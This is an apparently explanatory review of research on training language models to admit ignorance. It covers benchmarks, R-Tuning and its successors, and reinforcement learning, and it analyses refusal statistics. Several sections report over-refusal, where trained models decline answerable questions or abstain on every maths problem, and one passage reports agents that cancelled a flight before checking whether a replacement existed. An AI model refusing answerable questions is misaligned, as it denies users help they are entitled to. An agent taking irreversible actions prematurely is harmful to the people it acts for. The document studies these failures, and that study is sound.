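# Does training a model to admit ignorance generalize beyond the trained cases?

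## What admitting ignorance means, and what would count as generalizing

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Companies then train it on examples of helpful responses to make it an assistant, which will answer almost anything, including questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so a reliable assistant would ask for it. Many models answer anyway when a question leaves out information like this.

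Researchers call the better response abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the model lacks the knowledge, information or means to give a reliable one. Developers can train for it by showing a model such questions with suitable replies. Researchers disagree about what the model learns from those examples. It might acquire a general tendency to hold back when it has no good basis for an answer, or it might learn separate habits, each tied to questions that resemble the training examples. The difference matters in practice because no training set can cover every reason a model might be unable to answer reliably. A model that abstains on only some of these questions may even do harm, because a user who has heard "I don't know" several times will reasonably take the next confident answer as a sign that the model does know.

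### Abstention and safety refusal

A model may say "I can't help with that" because it doesn't know the answer or because answering would be harmful, as when someone asks how to build a weapon. The second case is a safety refusal, in which the model could answer but declines. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts both as abstention but separates the grounds for it into three categories: the query (can anyone answer it?), the model's knowledge (can this model answer it?) and human values (should the model answer it?). Only the first two concern ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding an older dataset's safety questions from their collection.

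A model can abstain without saying "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering the question directly, including a request for the missing detail, a correction of the user's mistaken assumption, or a partial answer with clear caveats. Because this definition is so broad, they needed a judge to classify responses. They used a small language model, which agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. That is good enough to show large effects, but a gap of two or three points between models could easily come from the judge's errors.

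### Kinds of ignorance

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts them into six scenarios, which fill the first six rows below. The last two rows are the knowledge gap, from Wen and colleagues, and the missing tool, from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that carry out tasks with software tools.

| Kind of ignorance | Why no reliable answer is available | Example |
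|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has a settled answer, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended | What audience score does the newest season of *The Rings of Power* have now? |
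| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | The problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it | How fast is the top of the ladder sliding down when it is 3 metres up? (no length, no other speed) |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? (which team?) |
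| Knowledge gap | An answer exists, but this model did not learn it | What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation? (a German film and theatre director) |
| Missing tool or file | The model lacks the means to do the task | Send a Slack message (with only email tools available) |

OLMo 7B, a small open model, failed to abstain and replied that Orwell began *Tom Sawyer* in 1938 and finished it the following year. On the ladder question, s1.1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, wrote in its reasoning that the problem gave no length for the ladder. It then tried several lengths of its own and chose one of the multiple-choice options. So a model can correctly identify what is missing and still not abstain, and training might improve how often it abstains without changing how well it identifies the gap.

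Experimenters favour questions with underspecified context, also called missing-premise questions, because they are easy to make. Deleting a needed fact from a solvable problem makes it unanswerable. The original problem then serves as a nearly identical question that the model would be wrong to decline.

Knowledge gaps are harder to handle because the fault lies in the model. One model may have learned what Schlingensief did for a living and another may not, so researchers have to question each model to find out which items it should decline. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats avoiding wrong answers and avoiding unanswerable questions as separate goals. The usual method estimates how uncertain the model is about its answer and has it decline when the uncertainty passes a threshold. But a model can be certain of its answer to the Orwell question, and the paper argues that separating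 answerable questions from unanswerable ones takes a different signal. If that is correct, a model could become good at one task and stay bad at the other, and we could not infer from a result about missing premises how it would handle questions about obscure theatre directors.

*AbstentionBench* includes requests that a text-only model cannot fulfil, which resemble tasks with missing tools or files. When asked to translate an audio file from Italian, OLMo 7B invented a speech about national security. The problem is harder for an agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, because it may learn only halfway through that the task is impossible, and by then it may have done something irreversible. Liu and colleagues observed agents that cancelled a flight and only then discovered that no suitable replacement existed.

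These categories are somewhat arbitrary, and Kirichenko and colleagues say theirs are "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". The Olympics question and the *Rings of Power* question are in different rows, yet both depend on dates. Someone who trained a model on questions like the first and tested it on questions like the second could report success on a new kind of ignorance, but a sceptic could fairly reply that the model had learned to express doubt about anything recent.

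### Two ways to train a model to abstain

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example questions with the responses they want, then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable. To teach abstention, they use "I don't know" or a longer explanation as the response to questions the model should not answer. Wen and colleagues describe one version in which researchers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and trained on the result. The model learns to imitate the examples, but they don't identify which feature of a question made declining correct. If every training example is an arithmetic problem with a number missing, a model can fit the examples by declining when a number is missing, by declining problems written in that style, or by saying "I don't know" more often in general.

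In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that when only success is rewarded, admitting ignorance scores the same as an error, so even a wild guess scores better on average. The natural fix is to give a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining some value *c* in between. A model that would be right with probability *p* scores *p* on average by answering and *c* by abstaining, so it does best to answer only when *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.4, for example, the model should abstain on a question it has a 30% chance of getting right.

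Arora and colleagues found that, in practice, standard training methods often fail to teach a model to abstain only when it should. In one experiment they trained a small network to move through a maze, where it could either try for a goal or walk to a safe square close by. With one standard method, when the reward for the safe square was 0.3 or more, the network went there every time, although every maze had a route to the goal. At 0.1 it almost stopped using the safe square. They also show a language model that ended up abstaining on every mathematics problem. Once a model nearly always abstains, it rarely produces a correct answer for the scoring rule to reward, so training barely pushes it to start answering again. They propose a different training objective that maintains this push.

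### Three hypotheses about what the model learns

The most hopeful hypothesis is that training produces a general disposition to admit ignorance. Wen and colleagues call this abstention as a "meta-capability" and list it as an open question. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on some kinds of ignorance will also abstain on other kinds, while still answering the questions it can. The most striking recent support is in *AbstentionOPSD*, where Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single payphone problem with a missing price and saw more abstention on unanswerable questions in history and graduate-level science.

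The patchwork hypothesis holds that the model has learned separate refusals that stay close to the examples, so abstention should be strong on questions like the training data and weaken as questions become less similar. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how individual training examples affect abstention, summarizes earlier work as finding that fine-tuned abstention carries over poorly between domains and models. Earlier evidence was divided. Wen and colleagues report that the developers of R-Tuning, a well-known method, argued that the skill does not depend on the task, while another group found that it does.

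A third possibility is that training produces a blanket shift, making the model more likely to say "I don't know" whatever the question. The model that abstained on every mathematics problem is the extreme case. A blanket shift does not fade with distance from the trained cases, so a researcher who tested only unanswerable questions would see abstention rise in every subject, which would look like perfect generalization. The researcher would have to test answerable questions too to detect the shift.

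Mixtures are also likely. A model might decline more questions that resemble school mathematics problems and answer everything else as often as before. It would then wrongly decline answerable arithmetic questions but no others, so the rate of false abstentions in one subject is weak evidence about the rate in another. A test therefore needs answerable questions that are as far from the training data as the unanswerable ones.

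### How far a test lies from the training data

Claims of generalization vary widely in what they cover, so it helps to rank them by breadth. A model's abstention training might, for example, consist entirely of arithmetic word problems with one number removed.

1. **New questions.** The test uses other arithmetic problems, again with a number removed.
2. **New subject.** The test uses chemistry or history questions that lack a needed fact.
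3. **New kind of ignorance.** The test uses false premises, unknown futures or knowledge gaps.
4. **New setting.** The model works as an agent with tools, and has to stop or ask in the middle of a task.

Success on the first rung is consistent with all three hypotheses. Success on the second is harder to explain with the patchwork hypothesis, and success on the third should rule that hypothesis out unless the patches are very large.

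The rungs do not always come in order. Liu and colleagues include a request to email "the patient's record" that never says which patient. For the imaginary arithmetic model, this would be a new setting and a new subject but the old kind of ignorance, since a needed fact is again missing. Anyone reporting a result therefore has to say which of the four things was new. Li and Gu's history and science questions were missing a premise, as the payphone problem was, so that transfer belongs on the second rung.

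A "held-out" test uses material kept out of training, but the label doesn't specify how that material differs from the training data. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a small model to abstain by reinforcement learning, reports better abstention on two benchmarks that the model never saw in training. The questions were therefore new, but whether the subjects and the kinds of ignorance were also new depends on what the training set contained. Sometimes it is even in doubt whether the questions were new. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that part of one dataset in their collection has a sister portion in the training data of the Tülu models, so those models had already trained on similar questions.

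In a conversation, a model abstains by what it writes, but on the last rung abstaining also depends on what it does. When an agent's task is to change something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, Liu and colleagues count it as abstaining only if it has not taken the consequential action and ends with an explicit refusal or a question to the user. An agent that stops without refusing or asking fails, and so does one that sends the money and then expresses doubts. Training on question-and-answer examples gives a model no practice in abstaining before it acts.

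### Recall, precision and false abstention

Abstention has three main measures. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

Suppose a test has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and four invented models take it.

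| Model | Declines, of 100 unanswerable | Declines, of 100 answerable | Recall | Precision | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Never declines | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Selective | 80 | 5 | 80% | 94% | 5% |
| Reluctant | 80 | 60 | 80% | 57% | 60% |

The model that always declines has perfect recall but is useless. The selective and reluctant models, in the last two rows, have the same recall, so a paper that reported only recall would rank them equal. Their precision differs here, but precision also depends on the mix of questions. If the model that always declines were given 900 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, its precision would rise to 90% even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Its false-abstention rate would still be 100%.

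Even so, published figures need careful reading. Wen and colleagues define recall so that an answerable question the model got wrong also counts as a missed chance to abstain. If the selective model got 15 answerable questions wrong, its recall under that definition would be 80 out of 115, or 70%. The false-abstention rate can also be misleading. The selective model might have given wrong answers to all five of the answerable questions it declined. Abstaining would then have been correct, but all five would still count as false abstentions. Measuring how many correct answers were lost through training requires checking which questions the model could answer beforehand.

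Pairing each unanswerable task with an answerable twin allows a stricter score. Liu and colleagues give credit only when a model acts on the version it can do and abstains on the version it cannot. A model that always abstains or always acts scores zero. A model that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

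Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to separate a blanket shift from a real gain in telling cases apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to models that must decide whether to act. Sensitivity is how well a model distinguishes cases where it should act from cases where it shouldn't. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before acting. They describe two models with nearly the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time.

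Sensitivity for abstention is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is recall and *F* is the false-abstention rate. The function *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the table, the selective model has a *d′* of about 2.5 and the reluctant model has about 0.6.

The formula also shows why a blanket shift is sometimes harmless. If a model with a *d′* of 3 becomes readier to decline, so that it abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions instead of half, its false-abstention rate rises from about 0.1% to about 4%. For a model with a *d′* of 1, the same change raises the rate from 16% to 61%. A model that already separates the cases well needs only a lower threshold, and its behaviour then makes the blanket shift hard to tell apart from the general disposition.

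A shift of this sort can generalize widely. When Dong and colleagues trained models to act more readily, the change carried over to six other benchmarks, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for models that had been too ready. Similarly, a model that answers far too many questions could score better on distant tests of abstention after training that made it decline more often without teaching it which questions to decline.

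## Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong: R-Tuning, its successors and over-refusal

Knowledge gaps differ from model to model, so researchers have to quiz each model before they can train it on its own gaps. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method based on such a quiz, and many later methods are either copies of it or attempts to fix it.

They objected that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to produce something that looks like an answer whether or not it has one. A model learns nearly all of its facts while learning to predict text. Some of the example answers in fine-tuning contain facts it never learned, and it has to reproduce them anyway. Later work supports this diagnosis. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed unfamiliar claims from fine-tuning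 data. The resulting models wrote a larger share of true statements in every comparison, by up to 21 percentage points.

R-Tuning keeps the unfamiliar facts but adds an admission of doubt. It has four steps:

1. Put every training question to the original model once.
2. Compare its replies with the answer key. Questions it got right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. After the correct answer in each example, add a question asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its own knowledge. The reply is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
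4. Fine-tune the model on both sets together.

An uncertain example still contains the right answer, followed by an admission that the model would not have found it. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the right answer with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "It is not known."

### High refusal rates on questions that have no answer

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models (OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B) and tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions. FalseQA contains questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC contains questions about things that do not exist, such as how long an animal called the Leogoteo lives. SelfAware includes questions such as what gives life to high-energy particles. The table gives the range of refusal rates across the three models.

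| Test set | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 87–97% | 2–18% | 9–24% |
| NEC | 96–99% | 1–21% | 2–7% |
| SelfAware | 91–97% | 5–35% | 17–28% |

The comparison models had a fair chance to decline, since their prompt told them they could. The main version of R-Tuning always writes an answer first, so its "refusals" are presumably answers followed by "I am unsure." The version that declines outright scored at least 98% on all three sets.

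These are large effects, and they look like transfer to a new kind of ignorance. R-Tuning taught the model to express doubt on questions that had known answers but that it had gotten wrong, while the test questions had false premises or invented subjects. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. They also trained on five datasets at once and tested on a sixth, where confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones somewhat better after R-Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. For the largest model, the average precision of that ranking was 80% with R-Tuning and 76% with ordinary fine-tuning.

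But the refusal tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to say "I am unsure" every time would have scored 100% on all three sets. Zhang and colleagues left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions and used only its 1,032 unanswerable ones.

One test in a second project had a similar limitation. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and sampled ten replies to each. If all ten were right, they counted the question as known and used one of the model's own correct replies as the training response. Otherwise, the training response was a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They called this an "Idk" (I don't know) dataset. After supervised fine-tuning on it, the model declined to answer 98% of the questions in ALCUNA,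 which asks about artificial entities that no model can have read about.

Little of that 98% comes from the training. Before any fine-tuning, the model already refused 92% of ALCUNA questions when prompted to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Invented entities may simply be an easy case. HypoTermInstruct, a dataset from March 2026, is used to train models on invented terms and contains 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions. NEC and ALCUNA would test such a model with new questions about a kind of ignorance it was trained on, so high refusal rates there would be weaker evidence of a general disposition to admit ignorance.

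### What happened to the questions the models could answer

An appendix to *R-Tuning* contains the figures needed to work out false abstentions, which most of this literature calls over-refusal. For the blunter version, Zhang and colleagues give the share of questions the trained model answered, along with the original model's accuracy on all the questions and on that share. From these we can calculate how many questions the trained model declines that the original model got right.

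The most informative test is ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. Zhang and colleagues trained on questions from 15 of its 31 domains and kept the other 16 for testing.

| Model | Declines, of questions it used to get wrong: trained domains | The same: new domains | Declines, of questions it used to get right: trained domains | The same: new domains |
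|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 80% | 69% | 12% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 80% | 84% | 16% | 49% |
| LLaMA-13B | 84% | 86% | 17% | 40% |

For the two larger models, recall held up in the new domains, but false abstentions more than doubled. *d′*, which measures how well a model separates questions it can answer from those it can't, fell from about 1.9 to 1.0 for LLaMA-7B and from about 1.9 to 1.3 for LLaMA-13B. A test with no answerable questions would have missed this decline. The kind of ignorance and the style of question were the same as in training, so a fairly small change from the training data was enough to cause the loss.

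The same calculation on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, does not show the pattern. LLaMA-13B declined to answer 43% of the questions it used to get right in the trained subjects and 37% in the new ones. Multiple choice is a poor setting for this measurement, though, because a model can be right by luck. Before training, LLaMA-7B scored 27% on the trained subjects, where guessing among four options would give 25%. After training, it answered only 10% of those questions, which may be about right for a model whose accuracy was so close to chance.

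Cheng and colleagues measured false abstentions, where a model declines a question it knows the answer to. They counted a question as known only if the original model had answered it correctly ten times out of ten. On new TriviaQA questions, the model after supervised fine-tuning declined 84% of the unknown questions and 43% of the known ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it declined 72% of the unknown questions and either declined or wrongly answered at least 35% of the known ones.

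In a side experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on Idk datasets built from the mistakes of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. If such training teaches a model to draw on its own memory, labels based on another model's memory should work poorly. As predicted, the share of known questions that Llama declined rose from 43% with its own labels to 61% with Mistral's and 81% with Baichuan's. The researchers concluded that each model needs its own dataset.

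The two borrowed datasets contained more "I don't know" labels, and the model trained on them also declined more of the unknown questions, 92% and 97%. The borrowed labels mostly made the model more likely to decline, since it still separated known from unknown questions nearly as well with them (*d′* of about 1.1 with Mistral's labels and 1.0 with Baichuan's) as with its own (about 1.2). Models trained on similar text probably have similar gaps in knowledge, which would explain some of this. But the model could also be judging how obscure a question looks, which would produce the same result.

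### The 2026 retest

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), by researchers at Naver Cloud and two Korean universities, tests R-Tuning with answerable questions included. The researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B on general, medical and science questions, once with R-Tuning and once with their own method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning (KWT). Both methods teach the model to write its answer and then add an "I don't know" marker if it is uncertain.

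One of their measures is the abstain false positive rate (A-FPR), the share of a model's correct answers that carry the marker anyway. A high A-FPR means that the model marks many correct answers as doubtful, though it still gives them. The measure leaves out wrong answers, so it has to be read alongside a measure of how many of those the model flags.

RefuNQ and SelfAware were both new to the models. R-Tuning flagged 73.3% of its correct answers on RefuNQ and 70.7% on SelfAware, while KWT flagged 19.7% and 17.1%. These results make R-Tuning's original refusal rates look much more like a general shift toward refusing than a meta-skill, at least for this small model.

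KWT's improvement largely disappears in an appendix that breaks the results down by whether the question had an answer, so the overall results don't show that KWT solved the problem.

| Test set | Method | Flags, of unanswerable questions | Flags, of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | R-Tuning | 100% | 94% |
| NEC | KWT | 67% | 50% |
| RefuNQ | R-Tuning | 95% | 88% |
| RefuNQ | KWT | 67% | 47% |
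| SelfAware | R-Tuning | 78% | 87% |
| SelfAware | KWT | 16% | 42% |

On RefuNQ, *d′* is about 0.5 for both methods. KWT flags fewer questions of every kind but is no better at telling which ones have answers. On SelfAware, both methods flag answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, and KWT does worse than the other method.

Some of the flags on answerable questions are justified, because a model this small will not know many of the answers. That probably explains the odd result on SelfAware too. One of its answerable questions is about the climate of northernmost Nigeria, which a small model could easily get wrong, while the question about what gives life to high-energy particles involves no obscure fact. Training on knowledge gaps seems to teach a model to notice obscure facts, which helps little when a question is unanswerable for another reason. This fits the argument in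 *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that avoiding wrong answers and avoiding unanswerable questions are separate goals.

### Why the training makes models decline too much

Part of the problem is how the questions are labeled. R-Tuning labels each question from a single attempt, but whether a model answers correctly often varies between attempts. When the Naver team asked Llama 3.2-3B each question five times on HaluEval, their general-knowledge set, it was right every time on 12% of the questions and wrong every time on 48%. For the remaining 40%, a label based on one attempt depends partly on luck. The Idk dataset avoids this by requiring ten correct answers out of ten, but this strict rule labels a question as unknown even if the model answers it correctly nine times. Cheng and colleagues found that stricter thresholds made the model decline to answer more often.

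Marking errors add to this. Exact-match marking rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the answer key. By this method, Llama 3.2-3B got 67% of the HaluEval questions wrong on all five attempts. The figure fell to 48% with a language model as judge, which agreed with a human marker far more often. Exact matching would therefore have trained the model to express doubt on nearly a fifth of the questions even though it could sometimes answer them correctly. After training, KWT flagged 25% of correct answers when the labels came from exact matching and 11% when they came from the judge.

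Training examples can conflict even when their labels are accurate, a problem that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call static conflict in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They compared Llama models' internal representations of known and unknown questions and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. For example, a model may represent questions about the birthplaces of two minor politicians almost identically but be able to answer only one. Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer that question and decline the other.

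Contradictory labels lead to over-refusal instead of cancelling out because researchers usually take the model's most probable reply at test time. Suppose a model cannot tell which of 100 questions it can answer, and 60 of them are labelled "I don't know." It fits these labels best by giving that reply a probability of 0.6 on every question, so at test time it declines all 100, including the 40 it knew. The training mix used by Zhu and colleagues makes this outcome likely, because it has four unknown questions for each known one.

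Zhu and colleagues also describe a "dynamic conflict." The labels reflect what the model knew before training, but fine-tuning changes what it can recall. It becomes able to answer some questions it used to get wrong, while the training examples still label them as unknown. To measure this, they briefly trained Llama-3-8B on questions it already knew well and then tested it again. It improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had given the correct option a probability below one half.

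That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it counts even small increases in the probability of the right answer. With a rehearsal set of the same size on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the model improved on only 12% of the questions it initially didn't know. Dynamic conflict is probably real, but for open-ended questions it looks like a smaller cause of over-refusal than bad or contradictory labels.

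Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, offer an explanation that would apply even if every label were right. Each training example nudges the model's weights in some direction, given by the gradient of the loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the example). To a first approximation, one step of training on example *a* changes the loss on another example *b* by

Δ*L*(*b*) ≈ −*η* (*g*ₐ · *g*_b)

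where *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the two gradients and *η* is the step size. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning *a* also teaches *b*. Now let *a* be an unknown question with the response "I don't know," and let *b* be a known question with the same response. Nobody wants the model to learn *b*. But the response is word for word the same, so part of what it learns from *a* is just to make those words more likely.

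Zhu and colleagues calculated how strongly each unknown question in their training data taught the model to refuse other unknown questions, and how strongly it taught the model to refuse known ones. The two effects had a correlation of 0.886, so the examples that best taught the model to admit ignorance also tended to be the ones that most made it decline questions it could answer. Zhu and colleagues accept that over-refusal "can only be alleviated, but not completely eliminated." Their evidence covers only single training steps, on two models and one dataset, so other kinds of training may be able to eliminate it. Still, the correlation is a reason to expect that, by default, training a model to admit ignorance will make it refuse more questions, both known and unknown.

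### Attempts at repair

To improve the labels, KWT scores each question by the share of five attempts the model got right and attaches the doubt marker only when all five failed. It then gives less familiar examples less weight in training, from full weight for a perfect score down to one-sixth for a score of zero. On HaluEval, the stricter labels alone cut the share of correct answers that were flagged from 50% to 22%, and adding the weighting cut it to 11%.

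The team also reports how many wrong answers each method flagged on new questions from the three training sets, so readers can check whether the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or just became more confident.

| Test set | Method | Flags, of wrong answers | Flags, of correct answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 90% | 50% | 1.2 |
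| HaluEval (general) | KWT | 56% | 11% | 1.4 |
| MedQA (medical) | R-Tuning | 90% | 75% | 0.6 |
| MedQA (medical) | KWT | 51% | 22% | 0.8 |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 74% | 44% | 0.8 |
| SciQ (science) | KWT | 22% | 4% | 1.0 |

KWT separates right from wrong answers slightly better on all three sets, but most of the fall in false alarms comes from flagging fewer answers overall. On the science questions, it fails to flag 78% of wrong answers.

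The methods in the two papers led by Zhu, CRaFT (2024) and GRAIT, select training examples more carefully. CRaFT drops unknown questions that the model is in the process of learning. From the rest, it keeps the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about, so that the two groups overlap less. GRAIT picks the unknown questions whose gradients best represent refusal in general. It then gives more weight to those that teach the model to refuse unknown questions without also teaching it to refuse known ones.

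The results for Llama-3-8B on new MMLU questions cast doubt on both papers' claims that their methods cure over-refusal. The two papers report the same results, except that only the GRAIT paper includes a row for GRAIT.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Trade-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Original model, told it may decline | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33% | 16 |
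| R-Tuning-style labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 15% | 20 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37% | 34 |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 43% | 36 |

Neither method reduced refusals. Compared with R-Tuning-style labels, CRaFT more than halved the errors but also lost more than ten correct answers in every hundred questions. With GRAIT, the model lost about a quarter of its original correct answers. Both methods did improve the trade-off score, which Zhu and colleagues call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. It equals *C* − *W* × (*C*₀/*W*₀), where *C* and *W* are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training and *C*₀ and *W*₀ are the shares before. Declining at random scores zero, which is sensible, but the original model here was right about twice as often as it was wrong, so one avoided error counts as much as about two correct answers. Weighting them equally would leave little difference between CRaFT and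 R-Tuning-style labels.

GRAIT's best result is on the older Llama-2-7B, where it cut wrong answers on MMLU from 53% to 27% while correct answers fell only from 46% to 44%. The model thus became better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't. R-Tuning-style labels did much worse, with 40% wrong answers for a similar number correct. Removing the weighting designed to prevent over-refusal lowered correct answers by less than one percentage point on MMLU for either model. The choice of known examples mattered far more for Llama-3-8B. Replacing the most securely known questions with random known ones raised correct answers from 50% to 61% but also tripled wrong answers.

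Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer the better one. When Cheng and colleagues added it, correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 29% to 39% of all questions, while correct refusals fell from 46% to 39%. Their combined share rose by about three points, so here too much of the change was a trade of correct refusals for correct answers.

It may be more practical to make false alarms less harmful. If the marker comes after an answer, the user can ignore it and still use the answer. When the Naver team replaced whole answers with the marker, accuracy on the medical questions dropped from 18.5% to 7.5%, because the model withheld answers that it would otherwise have given correctly. Wu and colleagues use a similar idea for long responses, training a model to write its full reply and then list the claims it is unsure about. These designs preserve information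 that a refusal would discard, but they don't make a model any better at identifying the limits of its knowledge, and they wouldn't help an agent that is about to delete a file.

### From one trivia set to another

If fine-tuning a model on questions it gets wrong taught it to recognize its ignorance in general, that ability should transfer easily from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. Both datasets consist of short factual questions with short answers, and they involve the same kind of ignorance. CRaFT and GRAIT both test this transfer.

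Both methods transferred poorly to Natural Questions. Llama-3-8B's trade-off score there was 0.4 after CRaFT, about what the original model would have scored by declining at random, and −4.4 after GRAIT, worse than random. The original model scored 5.0 with just a prompt telling it that it could decline. With Llama-2-7B, CRaFT narrowly beat the prompt and GRAIT scored zero. Transfer between multiple-choice exams was much better. After training on MMLU with GRAIT, Llama-3-8B scored 34 on ARC, a set of science questions, compared with 6 for the prompt.

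Some of this comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no "I don't know" labels, also cut Llama-3-8B's correct answers on Natural Questions from 40% to 21%. The trade-off score counts that drop against every trained model but not against the prompted one.

CRaFT and GRAIT also report different refusal rates for similarly trained models. Both papers trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 TriviaQA questions using R-Tuning-style labels, with four unknown questions for every known one. In the CRaFT experiments, which updated all of the model's weights, the model declined to answer 57% of Natural Questions. In the GRAIT experiments, which used LoRA to freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones, it declined none. On new TriviaQA questions, the model declined 41% in the CRaFT experiments and 15% in the GRAIT experiments. The learning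 rates also differed, so it is unclear which setting was responsible. Neither setting depends on which questions the model can answer correctly, yet together they determined whether its trained refusals carried over to a second set of trivia questions at all.

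## Reinforcement learning on unanswerable questions: a failure to transfer and a partial success

Before fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know," somebody has to decide which questions it should decline, and those decisions go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning can avoid this, because it scores the replies that the model is currently writing. The experiments below mostly use a method called GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply's score is compared with the group's average:

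advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Training on questions about dates

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, which has more than 20,000 questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a long document. For example, when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974, a model can find the answer, Pierre Fabre. The same question about 1966 to 1967 has no answer, but GPT-4o still answered Pierre Fabre. TimeQA has an easy version with explicit dates and a hard version with vaguer ones, such as "early 1980s."

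Some of the models learned to reply "No Answer" by supervised fine-tuning. A 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) model also went through reinforcement learning, after a warm-up on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o1. This worked well on TimeQA itself, where the small model gave exactly the expected reply to 43% of the easy questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether abstention carried over to three benchmarks unrelated to dates. SQuAD asks about short Wikipedia passages, and 1,531 of the 3,000 questions they drew from it have no answer in the passage. MMLU and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text) are multiple-choice, and the team made 12% of those questions unanswerable by deleting the right option.

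The paper gives raw counts. On SQuAD, they convert to these rates:

| Model | Training on TimeQA-Easy | Recall | False-abstention rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 13% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 7B | Supervised | 69% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 1.5B | None | 83% | 71% | 0.4 |
| 1.5B | Supervised | 69% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model correctly abstained on 1,062 of the unanswerable questions instead of 193, but its false abstentions rose from 19 to 330. Most of the change came from a greater overall tendency to abstain, since *d′*, which measures how well the model distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones, barely changed.

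Zhou and colleagues write that both sizes showed "consistent improvements in true positives" after this training, but in their table the 1.5B model's correct abstentions on SQuAD fell from 1,266 to 1,052. The change was arguably still an improvement, because the untrained model had declined about 77% of all the questions and its false abstentions fell even further. The two models started with very different recall and finished with the same recall, so fine-tuning seems to have moved both towards a similar rate of abstention while making them slightly better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

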